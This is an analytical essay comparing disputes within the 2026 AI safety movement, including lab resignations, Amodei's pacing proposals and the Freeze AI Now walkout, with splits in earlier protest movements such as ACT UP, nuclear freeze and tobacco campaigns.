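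Researchers had these fears before 2026. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, which Nolan cites, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The typical figure was 10% when the question specified people losing control of advanced AI. Researchers' willingness to voice these fears while still employed by a frontier lab probably changed more in 2026 than the fears themselves did. They could also now point to the recent hacking incidents.

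On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public, so each had a large financial interest in how people judged its attitude to safety.

### Whether to stay

Coxon asked other researchers whether they should put their heads down or "call for different conditions". Yoshua Bengio was blunter in his October essay, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

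The usual argument for staying is that someone less careful would do the work instead. Coxon said Anthropic's staff believe that no rival will act as responsibly as they will. Marks similarly said companies keep building partly because they fear less responsible competitors. The argument depends on who would replace the people who leave and whether those who stay can change what their employer does.

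Amodei's second essay on pacing, published on 30 November, offers some evidence about employees' influence. Amodei says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some candidates may name a practice to seem like a good fit for Anthropic. If Amodei is right, researchers can influence a company by refusing to work there, which supports Bengio's case for leaving.

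On 9 October, the day after Bengio's appeal, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press gives both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and replied that talking to METR was his job.

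Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the messages. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee might break a confidentiality rule while raising a legitimate concern. But whatever the reason for the dismissals, they could discourage other employees from raising concerns, and the three researchers said they feared that the company's messages about the case had already done so. That would weaken the argument for staying, which assumes that safety staff can object from inside.

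The dispute resembles the one in ACT UP over whether to keep meeting government officials. Coxon and Hubinger both take the risk of extinction seriously, yet Coxon left and Hubinger stayed. The reason seems to be that they disagree, as Extinction Rebellion's founders did, about what will work. This is only a guess from public statements, and people also stay in jobs for money, friends and interesting work.

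### Pacing, a freeze and a ban

By the autumn, people who agreed that AI was moving too fast were making three different demands. Amodei's November plan would let companies keep building stronger models under new laws. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, submit to outside testing, and give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees. The government could block training or releases that posed an unacceptable risk. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.

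| | What it would stop | Whom it would bind | What could continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pacing (Amodei)** | Unacceptably risky training and releases; immediate use of a much stronger model to improve its successor | Frontier labs, under US law | Training stronger models |
| **Freeze or pause** | Further development, until there are rules or an agreement | American developers in the October walkout's version; developers everywhere in PauseAI's | Use of existing models |
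| **Ban on superintelligence** | AI far more capable than people | Anyone trying to build it | Development below that level |

A freeze would take effect immediately, whereas a ban on superintelligence might stop nothing until a company came close to building it. Nobody can be sure how capable a model will be until it is trained, so a safe ban would probably have to set its limit below superintelligence, and the lower the limit, the more the ban would resemble a freeze. Sanders and Casar's bill combines a freeze with a ban.

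Public opinion is closer to pacing than to stopping. When Quinnipiac offered four options in September, 47% of Americans chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping the development of powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS also found that Americans wanted to slow AI rather than stop it. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) cites an AP-NORC poll in which 64% held that view. But a plan from a company leader is at a disadvantage, because 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the people who run AI companies.

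### Is Amodei's plan enough?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group founded by Daniel Kokotajlo, published its objections the day after the essay. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) supports the risk assessments, the outside testing and the embedded evaluators. The group also agrees that the government should be able to block a model, despite "many huge problems", because it trusts the companies even less.

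Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree mainly about time. Amodei thinks good choices can make the risks very small, and calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The AI Futures Project thinks reducing them that far would take many years of slower development. The United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, so the group concludes that an American slowdown probably has to be part of an international agreement. It wants the United States to pause research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate.

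The group also used a model of AI progress to estimate how much time Amodei's proposals would gain. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days for every improvement from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has committed to trying a 14-day waiting period, which would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four if the company kept it up.

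In these estimates, a waiting period delays the automation of AI research by roughly its own length, probably because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. Delaying a pretraining run (the first and largest stage of training) by six weeks delays automation by only two or three days because other research continues, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The group would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research.

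The figures are medians of very wide ranges from the group's own model, and they depend on how much AI already speeds up research. They are more useful for comparing policies than for forecasting. Even if the true delays were three times as long, they would still fall far short of many years.

Amodei opposes a pause because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The AI Futures Project partly agrees. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, it would favor resuming development as slowly as possible without losing the race, while trying to slow China down. They therefore disagree less about whether China matters than about whether a deal is possible and how much work it will take to make superintelligence safe.

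Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, has a related complaint about Anthropic's broader strategy. Amodei describes this strategy as a "Race to the Top", in which the company sets an example of responsible behaviour that others copy. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic can only set this example by also racing to build superintelligence, and that its standards are still "woefully inadequate".

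### Who should set the terms?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) responds to Amodei's September essay, which proposed evaluators inside every frontier lab, shared rules for labs in democratic countries, and coordination with China. Karpf objects more to who is making the proposals than to how much they would require. He thinks Amodei is sincere, but argues that all the proposals would benefit Anthropic and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way.

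Karpf concentrates on the evaluators, whom Amodei compared to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf answers that banks accept supervisors because the government requires it. Evaluators who earn a fifth of what the engineers at the next desk earn will eventually apply for jobs at the company, but if they earn as much as the engineers, they will depend on money from people invested in it. The AI safety field is also small, so evaluators and the people they evaluate are likely to know each other.

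The November plan answers some of this. It would require evaluators by law, let states pass stricter laws and leave companies liable for the harm they cause. Amodei does not ask for the protection from lawsuits that the tobacco companies sought in 1997. But the plan's requirement would not settle who pays the evaluators or where they work next, so Karpf's point about independence still stands.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means that an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it. Sacks has generally favoured lighter AI regulation and Karpf wants stronger enforcement, but both suspect Anthropic of writing rules that suit it.

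The charge has some merit, since large companies can afford audits more easily than small ones, and Karpf says that Anthropic already does much of the testing it wants to make compulsory. However, the waiting period would apply to models significantly more capable than earlier ones. Leading companies are the most likely to have such models, so Anthropic would be restricting itself along with its closest rivals. Slower competition might still suit a company that is ahead, so the plan's effect on Anthropic's position is hard to predict.

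### The Freeze AI Now coalition

The October walkout brought different people into the argument. Its organiser, Irreplaceable, launched in August. According to KQED, its founders include climate activists, leaders of civil rights organisations and national labour unions, and it aims to "give voice to anxiety and anger about AI".

Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partners, including National Nurses United, the Sunrise Movement, Women's March and Public Citizen. Irreplaceable later added four more, including the Campus Climate Network. Stop the AI Race, which campaigns against the race between AI companies, is on both lists, but PauseAI is on neither.

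Irreplaceable describes the danger in personal terms, saying people will not give up "our careers, our backyards, our privacy, or our lives" for AI companies' profit. It also quotes warnings from insiders Hubinger, Coxon, Gao, Altman and Amodei. The coalition uses these warnings as evidence for a freeze, even though Amodei rejects one.

Leicht predicted that a broad coalition would drop extinction from its demands. This coalition has not done so thus far, and it opens its case by saying that the people building AI think it could kill everyone. But some protesters at the rally outside OpenAI's headquarters carried signs about water use and about technology companies being unelected.

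Irreplaceable also invokes the million people who filled Central Park in 1982. The turnouts in 2026 were much smaller.

| Date | Event | Turnout |
|---|---|---|
| **17 September** | Stop the AI Race rally outside Dreamforce, a technology conference in San Francisco | About two dozen, according to Torrez |
| **20 October** | Walkout rally outside OpenAI | About two dozen, according to KQED |
| **20 October** | Walkout across 50 cities and campuses | No national total |
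| **21 November** | PauseAI rally for a moratorium | About 1,000, according to Mills |
| **5 December** | March in London, which Extinction Rebellion helped to organise | No figure yet |

The September figure comes from Torrez's *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (2026). The October walkout was probably larger overall than the San Francisco rally suggests. If two dozen people had come to each of 50 sites, about 1,200 would have taken part. Some campuses may have drawn more, but Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026) appeared two days before the walkout and could report only what students planned.

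Alex McCoy of Humans First had argued that hundreds of people would turn out over jobs and data centres but not over extinction. But PauseAI, which campaigns mainly about extinction, drew the largest known crowd. The comparison is not entirely fair, since PauseAI held one rally on a Saturday, while the walkout took place on a Tuesday at many sites. Still, PauseAI's crowd was more than three times the size of its previous largest, in February.

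### New splits and new alliances

Much of the conflict since July has been infighting. Researchers disagree about whether to work at frontier labs, and people who want slower development disagree about pacing and pausing. Neither Coxon's resignation nor OpenAI's dismissal of the three researchers was a schism in a movement, because Coxon was one person leaving an employer and OpenAI says it dismissed the researchers for misconduct. None of the main campaign groups appears to have broken up. The disagreement among insiders is also a new version of the split between two camps that Tegmark described almost a year before Coxon resigned.

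The alliances are newer. Altman and Musk, business rivals and personal enemies, both welcomed Amodei's September proposal. Nurses and climate activists now share a demand with people who mainly fear extinction. Extinction Rebellion's part in the December march also links climate protest to AI.

The walkout coalition could still divide later. A union might accept protection for its members' jobs, and a climate group might accept limits on data centres, but neither concession would satisfy someone who expects AI to kill everyone. Demanding a freeze lets the partners put off arguing about which concessions are enough. That may become harder if Congress offers one partner what it wants, as the dispute over the 1997 tobacco deal suggests.

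### What has changed in policy

None of the three demands had become federal law by early December 2026, though Sanders and Casar had introduced a bill and Amodei had proposed principles for one. The companies have changed more than the law has. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September and to its trial waiting period in November, but these commitments are voluntary and it can withdraw them.

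Opponents of data centres have achieved more. By the summer, New York and Texas had paused permits for large data centres, according to the Annenberg survey report. Pennsylvania's legislature approved new rules in its 2026–27 budget (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), although only 24% of the state's voters approved of how their governor was handling the issue. A polling analyst at Quinnipiac attributed people's unease to noise, water, taxes and not understanding exactly what the industry is.

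Fear of extinction probably did not prompt these decisions, since they came before the insiders' warnings in September. The decisions could slow AI somewhat by making computing power harder to get. But a company that cannot build in one state can look for a site in another, much as waste that one neighbourhood refused could end up in the next.

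## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares the seven historical movements with AI safety to show how often fear explains a split. Fallout has two rows because the American and British campaigns divided separately. For each split, the last column gives the best explanation that does not depend on fear.

| Movement | What made the risk personal | Did fear come first? | What the split was about | Wing that gained access | Policy result | Strongest rival explanation |
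|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fallout, US** | Strontium-90 in milk | Yes, but tests had paused | Communists in SANE | Moderate | Partial test ban | A Senate investigation |
| **Fallout, Britain** | Fallout and fear of nuclear war | Yes, but tests had paused | Breaking the law | Moderate, briefly, in the Labour Party | Britain kept its weapons | Russell's older belief in lawbreaking as publicity |
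| **Nuclear power** | Beaches near the reactor; Three Mile Island | The quarrel came before the accident, the schism after it | Cutting fences | Neither | State ban on charging customers for unfinished reactors | Fast growth under a consensus rule |
| **Nuclear freeze** | Talk of "prevailing" in a nuclear war | Probably, but with no clear date | One demand or many | Moderate | Weak House resolution; fewer MX missiles | Older groups' wider aims |
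| **Toxic waste** | Chemicals in homes | Yes | Owners' and tenants' needs; safe exposure; credit | Homeowners by disruption, EDF by partnership | Relocation; Superfund; 1994 order | Property and race |
| **AIDS** | A positive HIV test | Yes | Priorities; meeting officials | Moderate | Faster drug approval; wider definition of AIDS | Access that few members shared |
| **Tobacco** | Other people's smoke | Yes, by more than a decade | Legal protection for companies | Moderate | Deal failed; states settled | The companies' offer |
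| **Climate, Britain** | Warnings about survival; the 2022 heatwave | Warnings yes, heatwave no | Disruptive methods | Neither, clearly | Net-zero law; ban on new licences; harsher protest laws | Different beliefs about what works |
| **AI safety** | Jobs, data centres, insiders' warnings | Mostly no | Breaking the law; pacing or pausing | Moderate | Mostly voluntary commitments | Older beliefs about methods; jobs at the labs |

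Fear came before the split in most of the historical cases, but often by so many years that the order is weak evidence that fear caused it. ACT UP's members knew at their first meeting that many of them would probably die, but they worked together for several years before splitting. A fear present from the start can't easily explain why a movement split when it did.

An offer is a better candidate for what triggers a split. In five of the seven historical movements, activists fell out after an opponent or an official proposed terms or gave some of them access: the legal rally at Seabrook, the freeze resolution in Congress, McDonald's partnership with EDF, the committee seats for AIDS activists and the tobacco deal. Kretschmer explains why access is divisive. Allies in government make success more likely, but they also push activists towards some tactics and away from others. Whether activists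 see that as an opportunity or a trap depends on how much they already trust the government.

This pattern is visible only in hindsight, so the same cases cannot also confirm it. The British climate groups and SANE do not fit it.

### Testing the three accounts of fear

The time-horizon account, in which frightened people lose patience with slow methods, fits Russell's departure from the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament fairly well. The AIDS, tobacco and climate cases count against it. Many of the ACT UP members closest to death wanted to keep meeting officials, the tobacco campaigners who stressed urgency were the ones who wanted to compromise, and Extinction Rebellion gave up disruption five months after a record heatwave.

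A weaker claim may still be true, that urgency makes people work harder at whatever they already believe in. But almost anything a frightened activist does would fit that claim. Testing it fairly would require a record of what activists thought about methods before the scare, and nobody appears to have made one for any of these movements.

The cases give more support than one might expect to the idea that fear unites people. SANE and the British campaign both broke up while nuclear testing was suspended, and SANE divided again, over Vietnam, after the treaty had removed most of the fallout. Opponents of the MX missile worked together against a threat to their own homes. But ACT UP's New York chapter broke up when the news about treatment was at its worst, and owners and tenants at Love Canal campaigned separately even though they were breathing the same fumes.

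The cases differ in whether a single remedy would have protected everyone. Keeping the missiles out of Utah and Nevada would have protected every household there, and ending the tests protected everyone who drank milk. But buying out homeowners did nothing for tenants, and a new drug did little for patients without a doctor. Fear may therefore do more to unite people who need the same thing than people who need different things. This is a guess from a few cases, but someone could test it.

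The newcomer account, in which fear brings in recruits who change the movement, best fits the freeze campaign's June 12 Coalition. It does not explain the British case, where the campaign's president left, or the tobacco case, where most of the leading figures had known one another for years. The founders of the Treatment Action Group and Stop AI were also early members of the groups they left.

Growth can be divisive even when fear has nothing to do with it. Kretschmer argues that when money and members are plentiful, activists have less reason to stay together and settle their differences. The National Organization for Women, an American feminist group, is a useful comparison because it was not fighting a physical hazard. *Infighting and Insurrection* (Ghaziani and Kretschmer, 2019) describes two schisms in the organisation's early days, one over abortion rights and one over the Equal Rights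 Amendment, which many trade unionists opposed because it would have ended special protections for working women. The organisation survived both and went on to shape the movement. The group that left over abortion came to support abortion rights a few years later.

### What larger comparisons add

William Gamson's study of 53 protest groups is unusual because he chose them at random from hundreds active in the United States between 1800 and 1945. He measured success by acceptance, meaning that opponents recognised a group as speaking for legitimate interests, and by new advantages, meaning that the people it represented got something they wanted. *The Outcomes of Social Movements*, a textbook chapter, reports that 58% of the groups achieved at least one of these. Fuller reports that 49% won most or all of the new advantages they sought.

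Gamson also found that 43% of the groups had a formal schism. If splits are that common among protest groups of all kinds, a split in a movement against something frightening may need no special explanation.

The groups that split were less likely to succeed. *Was It Worth the Effort?* (Giugni, 1998), a review of research on what movements achieve, reports that groups with a single issue, central leadership and formal rules did better. But failure may cause groups to split. Ghaziani and Kretschmer add that formal schism was Gamson's only measure of conflict, so his results cannot show whether ordinary infighting does harm.

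The sample is also small. Suppose 21 of the 30 groups without a schism succeeded, and 10 of the 23 with one. That would be 70% against 43%, but chance alone would make the 27-point gap uncertain by about 26 points in either direction.

Several researchers reanalysed Gamson's data and came to different conclusions. Steedly and Foley (1979) found in *The success of protest groups* that unity mattered, though less than having many allies and not trying to replace opponents. Mirowsky and Ross found that central leadership and formal rules helped a group win acceptance but not new advantages. Goldstone found that organisation and tactics made no difference, and thought national crises mattered most.

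Mirowsky and Ross's distinction helps us understand the tobacco case. Matthew Myers won acceptance when he got a seat in the negotiations, but the deal he helped negotiate never became law. Moderates in AI safety similarly have plenty of acceptance but few binding rules.

In a 1997 comparison, Deborah Balser examined how political opportunities, official repression, resources and relations with other groups affected conflict inside four organisations: the environmental group Earth First!, the American Federation of Labor, and two groups from the 1960s, Students for a Democratic Society and the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee. According to Kretschmer, one wing of Students for a Democratic Society became more willing to use violence as its political opportunities closed, while another thought that throwing bottles at the police would lose public support.

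SANE's purge fits Balser's argument about outside pressure, but Women Strike for Peace survived a similar investigation, so pressure alone is not enough to split a group. Balser chose organisations that had serious factional conflict, so her comparison can suggest how pressure splits a group but not how often groups withstand it.

Division can also help a movement. In *Are You One of Those Women?*, McCammon, Bergner and Arch (2015) found that during the campaign for an Equal Legal Rights Amendment in Texas, between the late 1950s and the early 1970s, one group of women won support from the political elite by distancing itself from another. In Ghaziani and Kretschmer's account, the moderates gained allies in a legislature that had been largely closed to them by contrasting their limited proposal with the sweeping amendment. Legislators eventually passed the amendment too.

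This is one campaign in one state, at a time when attitudes to women's rights were changing across the country, so some legislators might have changed their minds anyway. But it adds to the experiments by Simpson and colleagues, in which radical aims did not make a moderate group more popular. Legislators have to choose between actual proposals, and may pay more attention to aims than the public does. If so, PauseAI's demand for a moratorium could make a testing law look modest in Congress even if it has no such effect on voters.

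According to Kretschmer, the Texas moderates deliberately exaggerated the division. McCammon and colleagues do not recommend this tactic as a first choice, because united movements probably do better where politicians are already willing to listen. Quarrels can also help a movement's opponents. Ghaziani and Kretschmer cite Whittier's finding that feminists' disputes over pornography in the 1980s and 1990s kept their organisations on the sidelines of the main policy campaigns, which gave religious conservatives an advantage.

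### Why seven cases cannot give a rate

These movements are well known partly because they split, so counting the rows can't show whether most frightened movements do. If 100 movements each lived through a frightening event and 20 split, historians might write about 16 of those 20 and only 16 of the other 80. Half of the movements they wrote about would then have split, although the true rate was one in five.

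Many cases are probably missing. *Movement Emergence and Success* describes local opposition to projects such as incinerators, waste sites and high-rise buildings as found everywhere in the United States. Historians have studied few of these campaigns, and nobody knows how many split.

Quarrels attract more notice when a movement is shrinking, so the famous splits probably also include too many that ended badly, which makes splitting look more dangerous than it is. The academic literature has the same problem because, as Ghaziani and Kretschmer note, research on infighting consists largely of case studies.

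The seven cases are not independent either. SANE took part in two of them, and David Kessler was the target of one campaign and an ally in another. All seven are mainly American or British and date from after 1950.

The coalition against the MX missile is enough to show that a nearby danger does not always divide people, and the National Organization for Women shows that a movement can split without one. Estimating how often nearby dangers split movements would require a list of movements drawn up before anyone knew which had split, and ideally surveys of their members before and after a scare. AI safety groups could still collect this kind of evidence by surveying their members now and repeating the survey after the next serious incident.

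### What is different about AI

Many people who want safer AI work for the companies building it. The older movements had only loose equivalents, such as the environmental organisations that accepted donations from polluters. This difference strengthens the lesson from AIDS and tobacco that activists who gain access to decision-makers are distrusted by other activists. Nobody in the Treatment Action Group depended on Anthony Fauci for a salary, yet other activists called its members an elite. The difference also weakens the lesson of the McDonald's campaign, in which a company under pressure turned to a respectable outsider for help, because a frontier lab can turn to its own safety staff instead.

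Employees also have a power that most of the older activists lacked. Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward, who studied movements of poor Americans, argued that poor people win concessions by withholding something institutions depend on, such as their work or rent. AI researchers are far from poor, but frontier labs depend on their work. A few hundred resignations could slow a company down in a way that a rally of a thousand people cannot. A single resignation probably brings little besides publicity, because the company can hire a replacement.

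The two wings of AI safety also share funders and staff. Sharing people is not unusual. Gerlach (2001), in *The Structure of Social Movements*, found that someone in the American environmental movement of 1969 and 1970 could lead one group and follow in another. Sharing funders is more of a problem because it makes a positive radical flank effect less likely, as Leicht warned, and because a few donors may decide whether a breakaway group survives. Kretschmer's argument about growth depends on money coming in from many sources, but PauseAI expected to run out of money in the same year that public concern about AI surged.

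The worst harm from AI has not happened. Three Mile Island and Love Canal are therefore poor guides to how people will respond to warnings of extinction, though they may show how people would respond to a smaller AI accident. The threat of nuclear war is a closer match. The nuclear freeze campaign grew very large without a disaster, but even *The Day After* held the public's attention only briefly.

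Leicht's point that nobody can measure progress against extinction also applies to disputes inside the movement. Drug trials helped settle the argument over protease inhibitors, but advocates of pacing and of pausing may get no such evidence until it is too late to act on it. Their dispute is therefore more likely to last, even if both sides argue honestly.

Some people also expect to have very little time. Six years passed between SANE's founding and the test ban, and twelve between the failed tobacco deal and the law that let the FDA regulate cigarettes. Faster wins, such as the Love Canal evacuation order and the FDA's first concession to ACT UP, involved narrow demands that officials could grant without a new law. Short deadlines strengthen the case for such demands.

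Shorter timelines weaken the case for holding out for a stronger law. Suppose a deal available now would remove 30% of a danger, while rejecting it gives a one-in-ten chance each year of winning a law that would remove 80%. With twelve years left, holding out has a 72% chance of success and removes 57% of the danger on average. With three years left, the chance is 27% and the average is 22%, so the deal is better. This assumes that accepting the deal rules out the stronger law, as Stanton Glantz feared with tobacco. If the deal instead makes a stronger law easier to win, the case for accepting it is stronger.

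If the deadline were wrong, the opposite conclusion would follow. People who accept poor terms because they expect disaster in three years may have to live with those terms for thirty.

AI also threatens people in different ways. A nurse may fear for her job, a homeowner for his water supply and a safety researcher for everyone's life. This supports the lesson of Love Canal and ACT UP that people can share an opponent and still need different things. It also makes the MX missile case a weaker reason for hope, because one decision protected everybody there, while a law that stops a data centre in Pennsylvania may not affect the nurse or the researcher.

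### Four pieces of advice

Advocates who want to avoid a damaging split might start by keeping their organisations separate. This worked for the pacifists of the 1950s and for the June 12 marchers, while the Clamshell Alliance tried to keep everyone inside one organisation and broke up. Gamson's finding about schism concerns groups that broke apart, so it doesn't count against organisations that were separate from the start. *The Outcomes of Social Movements* credits the civil rights movement's success partly to the variety of its organisations, one of which won court cases while another held sit-ins at lunch counters.

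The tobacco case shows the limits of this advice. The health groups had always been separate, but they still fought bitterly over a national deal because it would have bound all of them. Keeping organisations separate prevents quarrels over who controls the group, but not over an offer that affects everyone. In AI safety, the separation also has to be obvious to outsiders, which it was not after the attack on Sam Altman's home.

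More evidence supports agreeing on one demand. Gamson's single-issue groups did better, and "stop the tests" and the freeze both attracted people who agreed on little else. But the evidence is thinner than activists tend to assume. Faunalytics' research summary, *What Makes A Successful Protest Movement?*, lists a clear and consistent message among the factors with only limited evidence. By contrast, Ozden and Glover's *What makes a protest movement successful* finds a large body of evidence for nonviolence and large numbers of participants. The June 12 march had two demands and drew perhaps a million people.

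A shared demand can also hide a disagreement until someone offers to meet part of it, and the Freeze AI Now coalition faces this risk. Amodei and the AI Futures Project already agree on outside testing and on evaluators inside the labs, so a partial offer might be less likely to divide supporters of those demands. But those demands are much harder to put into a slogan, and they don't help someone worried about an electricity bill.

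The table gives the clearest support to contact between the wings, mostly through cases where it was missing. The Treatment Action Group and Myers both had reasonable arguments, but allies they had not consulted about saquinavir or the tobacco talks felt betrayed. Steedly and Foley also found that groups with many strong alliances did better than groups fighting alone, though this may be because successful groups attract more allies.

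The Texas campaign seems to contradict this advice, because the moderates there gained by treating the radicals as enemies. The two can be partly reconciled, since a moderate group can tell radicals in advance what it will propose and still disagree with them publicly. But it can't safely denounce a group in public while planning with it in private. Opponents would eventually find out, and the shared funding in AI safety would make the story easy to believe. The advice also doesn't apply to anyone considering violence, whom both wings have good reason to report.

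Preparing a next goal before a partial win is sensible, but very few cases support this advice. Kretschmer describes victory as a crisis for a movement, because people who cared only about the original issue leave and the rest have to choose a new one. The contrast between SANE's shift to the Vietnam War and the freeze campaign's shift to a test ban suggests that the safest next goal is one that members have already endorsed.

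Announcing that every concession will lead to another demand gives an opponent less reason to concede anything. The tobacco companies were willing to pay so much largely because they wanted the lawsuits to end. AI companies may be less deterred by the prospect of further demands, since they already expect regulation to tighten as models improve. Amodei describes the waiting period in his own plan as a starting point, so campaigners who accept it could ask now what would make it longer.
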